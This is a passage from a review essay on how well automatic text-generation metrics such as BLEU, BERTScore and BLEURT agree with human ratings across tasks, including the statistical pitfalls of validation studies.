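On SFRest, the highest correlation between a word-based metric and informativeness ratings was 0.28 for LOLS but 0.13 for RNNLG. The domain, references and rating method were the same, and each system had nearly 600 outputs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation also depended on the data set, as the highest for LOLS on SFHotel was only 0.14. The BAGEL figures have a wider margin of error, about ±0.14, because each is based on 202 outputs.

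The number of words per sentence, the simplest metric, had the highest positive correlation in the study, 0.33 with the informativeness of TGen's sentences on BAGEL. It had no significant correlation with the informativeness of LOLS's sentences, so a developer who had validated it only on TGen would have been misled about LOLS.

Overall, the metrics did best on BAGEL, the data set with the fewest references. Novikova and colleagues suggest that with five references, almost any output will match something in them. Gupta and colleagues later found the opposite in dialogue, where going from one reference to five raised every correlation. The kind of input may also explain the difference. The metrics agreed better with raters on informing sentences, and BAGEL contains only requests to inform the user, while the San Francisco data also include confirmations and goodbyes. The number of references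 can't be the whole explanation, because LOLS's 0.28 on SFRest is close to the best word-based result on BAGEL.

Crowd workers wrote the references, and some contain mistakes, such as "Fifth Floor does not allow childs". A program that learned this mistake would earn credit for repeating it.

The researchers also trained a model to combine word-based and grammar-based metrics. Its scores correlated highly with human ratings within a single domain, but it did not work well enough across domains.

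### Bad sentences and acceptable ones

Raters gave 79% of the sentences a 5 or 6 for informativeness, and no more than 7% a 1 or 2 on any criterion. Word-based metrics had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with informativeness among the low-rated sentences, but about 0.2 at most among the rest. This may explain the metrics' poor results on RNNLG, which produced very few bad sentences. A narrow range of quality can also lower a correlation by itself.

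Novikova and colleagues conclude that metrics can help developers find cases where a program performs poorly, but their correlations are only indirect evidence for this. The median of three whole-number marks is a whole number, so the low-rated group contains only 1s and 2s. A correlation within that group shows that metrics can distinguish terrible sentences from slightly less terrible ones, but not that they can pick bad sentences out of a large set of good ones. Four of the paper's examples suggest that picking them out is harder. The metric scores in these examples are averages over the word-overlap metrics, converted to the raters' scale of 1 to 6.

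| Output, or part of it | Raters | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "a hotel with internet access called the donatello" | 6 | 1.4 |
| "i did not find any restaurants that allows kids and serve moroccan" | 5 | 1.85 |
| "restaurant on the riverside called located at the riverside and at is" | 1 | 2.4 |
| "i but i but i but" (repeated) | 1 | 1.1 |

The garbled sentence about the riverside has the highest overlap score of the four. Even a much better metric would raise many false alarms, because bad sentences are rare. Suppose it flagged 80% of the bad sentences and 20% of the others. If 70 sentences in 1,000 were bad, it would flag 242, of which only 56 would be bad, so it would not be suitable for discarding outputs automatically. It would still be useful for finding errors, because a developer who read the 242 flagged sentences would find about three times as many bad ones as in 242 sentences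 chosen at random.

The researchers also tested whether metric scores could be used to tell which of two outputs for the same input was better, or that the two were equally good. The metrics were right 31% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% to 45% for random scores, and in most cases the difference was not significant. This was partly because raters often gave two sentences the same mark, whereas a metric with a continuous scale rarely produces a tie. After the researchers rounded the metric scores on SFRest to six levels, every word-based metric did better than chance on informativeness.

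### A system-level conclusion from two systems at a time

The paper's abstract is more favourable about whole systems, concluding that metrics "perform reliably" there. But each data set had only two systems, and a correlation over two points can only be 1 or −1, so the evidence amounts to three comparisons. In each comparison below, the system with more word overlap is listed first.

| Comparison | Informativeness | Naturalness | Quality |
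|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL: LOLS, TGen | 4.91, 4.77 | 4.67, 4.76 | 4.54, 4.77 |
| SFHotel: RNNLG, LOLS | 5.47, 5.27 | 4.99, 4.62 | 4.54, 4.53 |
| SFRest: RNNLG, LOLS | 5.29, 5.16 | 4.86, 4.74 | 4.51, 4.58 |

The program with the higher metric scores was also the one raters scored higher in six of the nine comparisons, including all three for informativeness, though chance alone would produce three out of three one time in eight. The six included all three statistically significant differences in human ratings (informativeness on SFHotel and SFRest, and naturalness on SFHotel), which is some evidence for the metrics. However, all three differences are between the same two programs, so they show little about how the metrics would rank others.

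On BAGEL, LOLS overlapped more with the references, but raters scored it slightly lower for naturalness and quality. Training on BLEU and ROUGE may have contributed to the higher overlap, much as training on CIDEr may have helped one captioning system score high on CIDEr. The differences in ratings were too small to be conclusive.

### The same texts at two levels

A data set with more systems allows a proper comparison between levels. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (Shimorina, 2018) used outputs from nine systems in the WebNLG Challenge, where the task was to describe sets of facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. For each of 223 inputs, crowd workers rated every system's text on a three-point scale for semantic adequacy, grammaticality and fluency. Each text had three ratings and, on average, three references.

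Across the nine systems, the only statistically significant correlation between a metric and a human criterion was METEOR's with adequacy. Across single texts, every correlation was significant. METEOR's with adequacy was 0.73, and the others, including those for BLEU and TER, ranged from 0.49 to 0.59. A researcher might therefore report that BLEU was invalid or moderately valid for this task, depending on whether they calculated correlations only across systems or only across single texts.

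The two results do not really conflict. A Spearman correlation across nine systems has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, and more if the researcher corrects for testing several metrics, while 0.1 is more than enough across 2,007 texts. The lack of significance at the system level therefore doesn't show that agreement was weaker there. Shimorina notes that Gatt and Krahmer, in their survey, called earlier validation studies inconsistent without mentioning that some had computed correlations across systems and others across sentences.

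Her sentence-level figures are also much higher than those of Novikova and colleagues. One likely reason is that she seems to have analysed the texts of all nine systems together, while they analysed each system separately. If some systems are much better than others, a metric can show a fair correlation over the pooled texts just by scoring the better systems' texts higher.

### BLEU in the Surface Realisation Shared Tasks

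The Surface Realisation Shared Tasks were competitions whose inputs were grammatical trees, much closer to the inputs of 2010 than to a list of facts. In the shallow track, the tree contained every word in its dictionary form, and the program had to put the words in order and inflect them. In the deep track, the organisers also removed function words such as auxiliaries and some prepositions, which the program had to restore. The only reference was the original sentence. Crowd workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate the output's readability and, in a separate experiment, its similarity in meaning to the reference.

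Mille, Belz and colleagues (2018), in *The First Multilingual Surface Realisation Shared Task (SR’18)*, report Pearson correlations above 0.95 between BLEU and human ratings of both meaning and readability in English, French and Spanish. They advise caution because there were only eight, five and six systems respectively. The English systems also varied widely, with BLEU scores from 8 to 69 out of 100. But BLEU ordered 26 of the 28 pairs of English systems as the raters did for meaning, and 27 for readability, so the correlation was not due only to a few very bad systems. This is strong evidence that BLEU can rank systems on a task other than translation, although the raters judged only the shallow track.

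Two years later, the raters judged both tracks, and BLEU's correlation with readability fell to 0.69 on one English data set and 0.67 on a Spanish one. Mille, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *The Third Multilingual Surface Realisation Shared Task (SR’20)*, suggest that it fell because many systems were now good, which made them harder to tell apart. Their published scores point to a different explanation. The table separates the English submissions by track.

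| English data | Shallow track | Deep track | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as in 2018 | 0.96 (8 submissions) | 0.06 (5) | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.93 (10) | 0.74 (6) | 0.79 |

Within the shallow track, BLEU was about as good as it had been in 2018. On the first data set, it ranked the eight submissions in the same order as the raters did, except for the bottom two. The problem came from the deep track, where Concordia, a team that adapted a large pretrained language model, had a BLEU score of 58. Two shallow submissions from the team BME had similar BLEU scores, 57 and 59, but their average readability was only 58 and 57, compared with 72 for Concordia. The Russian data fit this explanation, since they had no deep track and BLEU's correlation with readability was 1.00. The deep-track figures are very uncertain because three of the five submissions on the first data set came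 from one team.

A program that has to supply its own function words can write a fluent sentence that differs from the original. For example, where the original was the question "Will it not also be grandiose in its way?", Concordia's deep-track output was the statement "It will also not be grandiose in its way." BLEU still correlated at 0.94 with ratings of meaning over all 13 submissions on the first data set. This is less surprising because the raters compared each output with the same sentence that BLEU used.

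### Rankings of AMR-to-English systems

*A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems* (Manning, Wein and Schneider, 2020) avoided this overlap by not showing raters which sentence was the reference. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a graph of the concepts in a sentence and the relations between them. It leaves out tense, number and word order, so the graph for "Georgia labeled Russia's support an act of annexation" also fits a passive version.

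Nine annotators trained in AMR rated the outputs of five systems for 100 sentences, with two annotators per sentence. They judged fluency from the output alone and adequacy by comparing the output with the graph. Four of the systems were neural, and the fifth, by Manning, relied mainly on hand-written rules. The table also gives BLEU scores for the whole test set of 1,371 sentences and for the 100 rated sentences.

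| System | Fluency | Adequacy | BLEU, all | BLEU, rated 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konstas | 78.1 | 81.5 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Zhu | 71.6 | 74.1 | 31.3 | 38.1 |
| Ribeiro | 67.1 | 64.4 | 26.4 | 31.9 |
| Guo | 62.1 | 68.5 | 26.3 | 28.1 |
| Manning | 36.9 | 54.1 | 9.7 | 10.6 |

On the full test set, BLEU ranked the systems in exactly the same order as the annotators did for fluency. METEOR, TER and BERTScore ranked them similarly. But on the 100 rated sentences, BLEU gave the top two systems the same score, although the annotators had placed them more than six points apart on both criteria, and TER scored the second slightly better. A test set of 100 sentences may be too small for these metrics to separate good systems.

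The systems also differed in a way that a single score did not show but that could matter to a user. Annotators marked information as missing in 17.5% of their judgements of the rule-based system, compared with 34.5% to 47% for the neural ones. They marked information as added in 9% of judgements of the rule-based system, compared with 12% to 31.5% for the neural ones. One neural system inserted a reference to prostitution into a sentence about a laboratory that stored anthrax and plague.

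For single sentences, BLEU correlated at 0.40 with fluency and 0.52 with adequacy. BERTScore had the highest correlations, at 0.47 and 0.60. These figures again combine several systems, one of them far worse than the rest.

BLEU had been less successful on earlier AMR systems. Manning and colleagues cite a 2017 competition in which BLEU's ranking of five systems differed from that of human judges, including on which was best. They also cite a small evaluation by Guy Lapalme, in which annotators liked his rule-based program about as much as one rival and much more than another, despite its much lower BLEU score. In the 2020 study, the rule-based system was also the least fluent and least adequate, so a bias against such systems would not have changed BLEU's ranking.

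## What a low correlation on a new task shows, 2018 to 2021

By 2017, researchers had published many validation studies of BLEU, whose results ranged from almost perfect agreement with raters to none. Reiter reviewed them in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), using a method from medicine in which the reviewer selects studies by stated rules so that others can repeat the selection. He searched the titles in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, and added every report on WMT's annual study of metrics.

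Reiter included a paper only if it was in English, used a standard version of BLEU and gave a Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlation with a human evaluation. It also had to cover at least five systems, or five texts if it scored texts individually, and these could not all be human. He left out repeated results, so he used Reiter and Belz's 2009 paper on weather forecasts but not the 2006 version. This left 284 correlations from 34 papers. The study by Novikova and colleagues appeared too late to include, but Reiter judged it consistent with his findings.

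He called correlations of 0.85 or more high, those from 0.70 to 0.85 medium and those from 0 to 0.70 low. These thresholds come from medical research on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements used in place of the outcome doctors care about. For example, a trial of an AIDS drug may measure the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of waiting to see whether they live longer. A surrogate is useful only if drugs that improve it also improve the outcome. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical treatments, essentially accepts a surrogate only when reliable studies show a medium or high correlation.

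For machine translation, most of BLEU's system-level correlations were medium or high, but its correlations over single texts were poor. For other kinds of text generation, both correlations were poor. Reiter concluded that translation developers could use BLEU to sort good ideas from bad ones. He found no support for using it outside translation, to judge single texts, or as the main evidence that one system is better than another.

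The thresholds are crude, because Reiter applied the same ones to all three correlation coefficients. For the eleven German-to-English systems that Wei describes, BLEU's Pearson correlation of 0.923 would count as high and its Kendall correlation of 0.564 as low. A threshold of 0.70 is also strict for single texts, since the ratings of the experts who judged the Flickr8K captions correlated with one another at only 0.73. But Reiter used the same thresholds for every task, and BLEU did much better on translation than on the others, at least for whole systems.

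### Ten years of German and English

Reiter also found wide variation within translation. Every year from 2007 to 2016, WMT compared BLEU with human rankings of systems that translated news between German and English. It reported Spearman correlations until 2013 and Pearson afterwards.

| Direction | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
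| German to English | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| English to German | 0.26 | 0.58 | −0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Reiter infers that BLEU's validity depends heavily on the systems, the texts and how people judge them, and is therefore hard to predict in a new setting. Some of the variation in correlation may be due to chance. If the true correlation were 0.6 and ten systems took part each year, most of the yearly correlations would fall between −0.05 and 0.89.

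Chance is unlikely to explain the rise in the German-to-English figures, though, because each of the first six is lower than any of the last four. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest that the early contests included strong rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores. By 2016 few of these were left, and raters mostly preferred the statistical systems. If this explains the rise, BLEU became more valid for this task even though its formula didn't change.

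### Comparing metrics with outcomes

Medical researchers compare a surrogate with patients' health, whereas almost all the studies in Reiter's review compared BLEU with people's opinions of a text. These opinions are themselves a substitute for how useful the text is. Reiter found only one paper that compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task, and none that measured effects on real users.

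That paper, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (Belz and Gatt, 2008), tested 15 programs that chose which attributes to mention so that a reader could pick out one person or piece of furniture from a set. A program might choose size and colour, which a simple converter would turn into a phrase like "the large red chair". Participants read a description, called up the pictures and clicked on the one they thought it described. If a metric predicts usefulness, participants should be faster and make fewer errors with descriptions from higher-scoring programs, so the metric's scores should correlate negatively with both time and errors.

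| Metric | Reading time | Identification time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| NIST | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE-SU4 | 0.10 | −0.24 | −0.29 |

The only significant correlation is between NIST and reading time, and it is in the wrong direction, with higher scores going with slower reading. It depends on a single program, which had the highest NIST and BLEU scores and whose descriptions took participants 1.84 seconds to read, against 1.23 to 1.48 seconds for the others. If we leave that program out of the published data, NIST's correlation with reading time falls to 0.02 and BLEU's to −0.16. There is therefore little reason to think that descriptions closer to human ones are slower to read.

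The study is also too small to show that the metrics are useless. With 15 programs, BLEU's correlation of 0.04 with identification time is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5. Error rates did not differ significantly between the programs, so there was little difference in errors for any metric to predict. Belz and Gatt's more cautious conclusion, that resemblance to human texts "is not necessarily indicative of quality", is fair.

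### How a study can make a good metric look bad

A low correlation may reflect the texts and raters in a study as well as the metric. Psychologists have long known that an entrance exam may separate strong applicants from weak ones but still poorly predict how the admitted students will rank, because they all did well on it. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* reports that Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by its predictions within the selected group.

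Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017), in *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction*, review the formulas that personnel researchers use to correct for this. We can run the basic one, published by Robert Thorndike in 1949, in the other direction to see how far a narrower range lowers a correlation. Suppose that human scores follow metric scores along a straight line, with some scatter, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is r, the metric accounts for r² of the variance in the human scores and the scatter for 1 − r². In a new study where the metric scores have only u times the original spread, the metric's part shrinks to u²r², but the scatter stays the same. The new correlation is the square root of the metric's share of the total:

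$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

If r is 0.80 and the differences between the texts halve, the explained variance falls from 0.64 to 0.16 while the unexplained variance stays at 0.36. The correlation is then √(0.16/0.52), or about 0.55. The metric's errors stay the same size but are larger relative to those differences.

| Correlation over the full range | Half the spread | A quarter of the spread |
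|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The formula works well on an example from the textbook chapter *Direct Selection*. Scores on two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 0.66. Among people who scored above 1,200 on the SAT, the spread of SAT scores is 0.51 times as wide as in the full group. The formula therefore predicts a correlation of 0.41 for these people, and the actual correlation is 0.43.

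The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, that the scatter is equally wide along the whole line, and that the texts were selected by metric score alone. If they were selected by quality instead, the same formula applies with u as the ratio of the spreads of human scores. Metrics may well violate the assumption about scatter. In Novikova and colleagues' data, word-based metrics agreed better with raters among bad sentences than among acceptable ones. When the scatter is wider among good texts, restricting a study to them lowers the correlation by more than the formula predicts.

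*Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* warns that a legitimate correction needs accurate estimates of both spreads, which few studies report. The problem is worse when a metric moves to a new task. A five-point spread in BLEU may not mean the same for translations with four references as for chat replies with one, so u, the ratio of the two spreads, may not be meaningful. The formula can show that a narrow range might explain a low correlation, but not what the correlation would have been over a wider range.

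Unreliable ratings also lower correlations. The reliability of a set of ratings, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the texts, and the rest is noise. Random noise widens the spread of the ratings without making them vary with the metric. By a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904, the correlation a researcher observes is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{\rho}$$

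If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a correlation of 0.80 falls to 0.57, and even a perfect metric reaches only 0.71. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to text quality and to the metric score. It does not account for a bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for long answers.

A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for a single rating. Figures in Wei and Jia (2021), *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, imply values between 0.40 and 0.66 for the ratings that WMT collected from 2016 to 2019. The average of k independent ratings, each with reliability ρ, has a reliability of kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.5, averaging three ratings gives a reliability of 0.75 and would raise the observed correlation from 0.57 to 0.69. Averaging 15 gives a reliability of 0.94 and would raise the correlation to 0.77.

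The two effects can also occur together. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.5 over the full range and the spread of metric scores then halves, a true correlation of 0.80 would be measured as 0.32. A metric with medium validity by Reiter's thresholds would then look clearly invalid.

### How a study can make a bad metric look good

Researchers compare correlations from new tasks with those from translation, which may themselves be too high. Mathur and colleagues examined systems that were far worse or better than the rest. Such outliers can inflate a Pearson correlation by widening the range of quality, and the human translators in BLEU's original study may have had this effect. By the formula above, doubling the spread raises a correlation of 0.60 to 0.83.

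To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues took the median human score and measured how far each system's score was from it. They multiplied the median of these distances by 1.483 to get a typical distance, and discarded any system more than 2.5 times that far from the median. If seven systems scored 40, 70, 71, 72, 73, 74 and 75, the median would be 72 and the median distance 2, so the limit would be about 7.4 points and they would discard only the system that scored 40. A standard deviation works less well because the outlier inflates it.

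The table shows BLEU's Pearson correlation with human scores at WMT in 2019.

| Language pair | Systems | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to Kazakh | 11 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Chinese to English | 15 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Lithuanian to English | 11 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati to English | 11 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with its source sentence and uses no reference, was an extreme case. Removing two of the 22 English to German systems lowered its correlation from 0.92 to −0.01. For Gujarati, removing the outlier raised BLEU's correlation, because most metrics had scored that system too high. Mathur and colleagues point out that researchers should not simply drop such an outlier, since it reveals a real error in the metric. It seems best to report the correlation both with and without outliers.

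These results also bear on whether metrics become less valid as systems improve. WMT's organisers had found that correlations often fell when they looked only at the best few systems. Mathur and colleagues computed correlations for groups of four neighbouring systems at every level of quality and found them unstable throughout. For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgements on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation on the top four was −1. Correlations over such small groups of similar systems are too noisy to settle the question.

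Mathur and colleagues also compared pairs of systems, since developers mostly use BLEU to decide which of two is better. Papers typically reported gains of one or two BLEU points, but people judged the higher-scoring system to be better in only about half of the pairs with a difference of that size. Even among pairs three to five points apart, about a quarter did not differ significantly in human ratings.

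A different problem arises when all the systems in a validation study are alike. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) examined seven entries in an Arabic-to-English translation contest. Six were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same data. English speakers produced the seventh by choosing among automatic translations of phrases and editing the result. Human judges ranked this entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. The entry had "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott", for example, and "interfering" where the reference had "meddling".

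Among the six similar systems, BLEU's correlation was 0.93 with adequacy and 0.86 with fluency. Including the seventh system lowered these to 0.37 and 0.04. The paper reports the squares of these correlations. If the contest had received only the six automatic entries, a researcher would have found BLEU highly valid and seen no sign that it might fail on a different kind of system.

Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared Systran, a commercial rule-based system, with two statistical systems that translated from French. They had trained one of these on only a sixty-fourth of the available data, so that its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran.

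BLEU can make such errors because very different texts can have the same score. It only checks word order within matching sequences, so rearranging a translation at the points where no word pair matches doesn't lower its score. One 18-word translation with ten matching pairs has at least 8!, or 40,320, such rearrangements, most of them nonsensical. BLEU can still compare systems of the same type because they tend to make similar errors. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore considered it suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing radically different approaches.

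### Designing a better validation study

For new tasks, Wei recommends that a study include both varied systems and realistic variants of one system, such as copies trained on less data. Wei also advises researchers to split texts into words the same way for every metric, test differences between metrics with the Williams test, report both system-level and segment-level results, and publish their data.

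Wei sets the minimum at five systems because a smaller number cannot give a significant result. But with five, a Pearson correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant, and a study needs about 14 systems to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.70. Mixing simple baselines with the best systems makes the results more general, but it also creates outliers that inflate correlations. Researchers can address this by repeating the calculation without the extreme systems.

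Wei also recommends asking raters a single question about quality, because two sets of results are confusing. But in Reiter and Belz's weather study, a single question would have hidden the contrast between clarity and accuracy. Separate questions seem better, despite the confusion, when programs can differ in content as well as language.

### When a metric beats human raters

Even a flawed metric can be better than the human evaluation a developer can afford. Wei and Jia explain this in terms of bias and variance. Under their assumptions, the noise in human ratings averages out, while a metric's errors do not. But the metric's scores vary little from one set of texts to another.

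For example, WMT's ratings ran from 0 to 100, and in 2019 their standard deviation was about 29. Suppose one system is truly two points better than another. With 100 ratings for each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 4.1 points, so the raters will favour the worse system 31% of the time. With 1,000 ratings each, they will do so 6% of the time. A metric given enough texts will score the same system higher every time, and it will be wrong only if its bias on this pair is large enough to reverse the order.

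Wei and Jia compared metrics with human rankings on 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT, repeatedly drawing random samples of the data. BERTScore disagreed with the human ranking on 10% of pairs and BLEU on 14%. After correcting for the limited number of ratings and texts, they found BERTScore as accurate as a human evaluation with 600 ratings per system. A developer who can pay for only 100 ratings per system would therefore do better, on average, with BERTScore. Even a rater whose judgements contained no noise would need to judge at least 10,000 translations to detect a one-point difference reliably.

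The advantage did not carry over to summarisation. Wei and Jia compared 17 summarisation systems, using three expert ratings for each of 100 summaries per system. BERTScore picked the wrong system as better in 33% of the 136 pairs of systems and ROUGE in 30%, compared with 50% for guessing. No metric came close to the experts, however few ratings the experts gave.

Noisy ratings cannot explain this result, because fresh samples of the expert ratings disagreed on only about 7% of pairs. The experts could evidently tell the systems apart. This makes the comparison better evidence of a failed transfer than a low correlation alone, although it covers only 17 systems. The human task also changed, since WMT's raters compared each translation with a reference, as BERTScore does, while the experts rated summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

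Wei and Jia also assume that human ratings are unbiased. If crowd workers overlook errors that professional linguists would notice, collecting more of their ratings will not help, and agreement with those ratings is the wrong target for a metric.

### Which earlier findings hold up

The dialogue results hold up best against these objections, at least for single replies. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the average ratings were so reliable that noise could hardly have lowered the correlations. The replies varied widely in quality, from random lines to human answers. BLEU scores had a narrow range, with most replies scoring almost zero, because BLEU failed to detect these differences. In Lowe and colleagues' larger study, each reply had only one rating, but correcting for a reliability as low as 0.40 would raise BLEU's correlation only from 0.04 to 0.06.

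For captioning, the fall in METEOR's correlation from 0.52 on Flickr8K to 0.23 on machine-generated descriptions is harder to interpret. Unreliable ratings and a narrower range of quality could together explain it, even if metrics are just as valid for machine-written captions. If the ratings of the machine-generated descriptions had a reliability of 0.40, correcting for this would raise 0.23 to 0.37. The rest of the gap could arise if the range of quality was about two thirds as wide as Flickr8K's, and Flickr8K did have unusually many mismatched captions, which would widen its range. These calculations are rough because both correction formulas are for Pearson correlations and the figures are Spearman correlations.

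Comparisons between metrics on the same captions are more reliable, because noisy ratings lower every metric's correlation by the same factor and so don't change their order. Elliott and Keller's advice against single-word BLEU therefore still stands, as does Kilickaya and colleagues' finding that the best metric varied between data sets. The COCO competition resembles the Arabic contest because one unusual entry, the human captions, had excellent ratings but poor BLEU scores. BLEU's correlation of 0.05 with overall quality may therefore understate how well it compares machines with one another. BLEU was still biased against the human captions, since rater noise could not have put them so far ahead in the ratings.

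The low correlations Novikova and colleagues found for surface realisation are the most doubtful evidence against the metrics themselves. They calculated each correlation within a single program's output, and raters found most of the sentences good. If the spread of quality was half as wide as in a more varied collection, a correlation of 0.60 in that collection would have fallen to 0.35 in theirs, and noisy ratings would have lowered it further. That would fit the higher correlations Shimorina found across texts from nine systems. But a developer choosing the better of two good sentences from one program is working within that narrow range, where the metrics help little, whatever the cause of the low correlations.

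BLEU correlated negatively with the accuracy of weather forecasts, most likely because it favours some kinds of systems over others. The correlation became positive without the two programs that chose their own content, much as BLEU's correlation rose in the Arabic contest without the edited entry. A narrow range or random noise cannot explain the negative correlation, because neither turns a positive correlation into a negative one. With seven data points, though, it could still be chance.

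BLEU's strong results in the 2018 Surface Realisation Shared Task are also reliable, since they did not depend on a few outliers. In 2020 it again did well on the shallow track but underrated Concordia's deep-track sentences. For surface realisation, as for translation, BLEU was most dependable when the systems did the same job in similar ways.

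## Learned metrics moved between tasks, 2017 to 2022

From about 2017, researchers used neural networks to build metrics that might recognise correct paraphrases that BLEU misses. Some compare texts using a language model's internal representations, and others are trained to predict human ratings. Several papers tested whether these metrics would also work on a new task.

### Comparing texts through a language model

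*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a reference that reads "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares more words with the reference. BERTScore instead uses BERT, a neural network that Google trained to fill in missing words. BERT splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, "bank" has different vectors in sentences about rivers and loans.

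BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. If x is the reference, y the output, and |x| and |y| their numbers of tokens, then

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x}\max_{y_j \in y}\cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{y_j \in y}\max_{x_i \in x}\cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This is almost the same calculation as the greedy matching that Liu and colleagues tried on dialogue, except that they gave each word the same vector in every sentence. Suppose the reference is "people like foreign cars" and the output is "consumers prefer cars". The best matches for the four reference words have similarities of 0.8 (people), 0.9 (like), 0.5 (foreign) and 1 (cars), and recall R is their average, 0.80. Precision P is the average for the three output words, 0.90, so leaving out "foreign" lowers recall but not precision. F, the harmonic mean of P and R,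 is 0.85.

An optional step gives rarer tokens more weight, as CIDEr does. Another rescales the raw scores, which tend to fall in a narrow range, to make them easier to read. If random pairs of sentences score 0.85 on average, a raw score of 0.94 becomes (0.94 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), or 0.60. Rescaling does not change how the metric ranks systems.

*MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) combined BERT's vectors with Word Mover's Distance. BERTScore matches each word to a single word in the other text, whereas MoverScore can divide a word's weight among several. The two ways of matching did about equally well in a comparison on translations. Training BERT further to decide whether one sentence follows from another helped more than changing the matching method.

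Anyone who uses either metric on a new task assumes that a text is better the closer its meaning is to a reference, and that BERT's vectors represent the new task's texts as well as they represent translated news. The first assumption suits translation but is doubtful for dialogue.

### Learning from human ratings

ADEM, which Lowe and colleagues built for Twitter conversations, was an early metric that learned from ratings. A neural network turns the conversation so far, the reference reply and the reply to be scored into vectors c, r and s. The score is

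$$\text{ADEM} = \frac{c^{T}Ms + r^{T}Ns - \alpha}{\beta}$$

The constants α and β put the initial scores between 1 and 5. Training on 2,872 rated replies adjusts the matrices M and N to minimise the squared difference between score and rating. A reply scores well if its vector, once transformed by these matrices, resembles those of the conversation and the reference.

In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained BERT to predict a rating from a reference and an output. Because some experiments had only a few thousand ratings, they first trained it on about 6.5 million artificial pairs. They made these from 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by replacing words with BERT's predictions, translating the text into another language and back, or deleting words. In this first stage, BERT learned to predict automatic measurements of each pair, such as its BERTScore and whether one text implied the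 other. They then trained it on WMT's ratings of translations.

Using a metric trained in this way on a new task means assuming that raters there would mark texts much as the raters in its training data did. The assumption can fail if the topics, typical errors or criteria change. It can even fail within one task when systems improve, so Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT on poor translations and tested it on good ones. As the gap in quality grew, BLEURT without the artificial pairs soon fell below BERTScore and then below BLEU. With them, it fell behind only in the most extreme test, where it had about 640 training examples, all from the bottom of the quality range.

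### Transfer without new ratings

BERTScore's validity carried over from translation to image captioning, but only in one of its versions. Zhang and colleagues recommend the F version for translation. At WMT in 2018, its system-level correlation with human judgements was at least 0.988 for six of the seven languages translated into English. Zhang and colleagues also scored 12 entries from the 2015 COCO caption competition. The table gives the Pearson correlations of metric scores with two human measures: the share of captions that raters judged at least as good as a human caption, and the share they took for human writing. It also includes Zhao and colleagues' results for MoverScore.

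| Metric | As good as human | Taken for human |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| METEOR | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| SPICE | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| BERTScore, precision | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| BERTScore, F | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| BERTScore, recall with rarity weights | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| MoverScore | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A developer who kept the version recommended for translation would have had a much worse metric than METEOR. Precision probably did badly because it penalises a caption for correct details that the references leave out, as BLEU penalised SumTime's forecasts. Recall measures only how well the caption covers a reference's content. With 12 systems, F's correlation of 0.32 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.8, but recall's lead is large. Zhang and colleagues needed ratings of captions to see that recall was the better choice.

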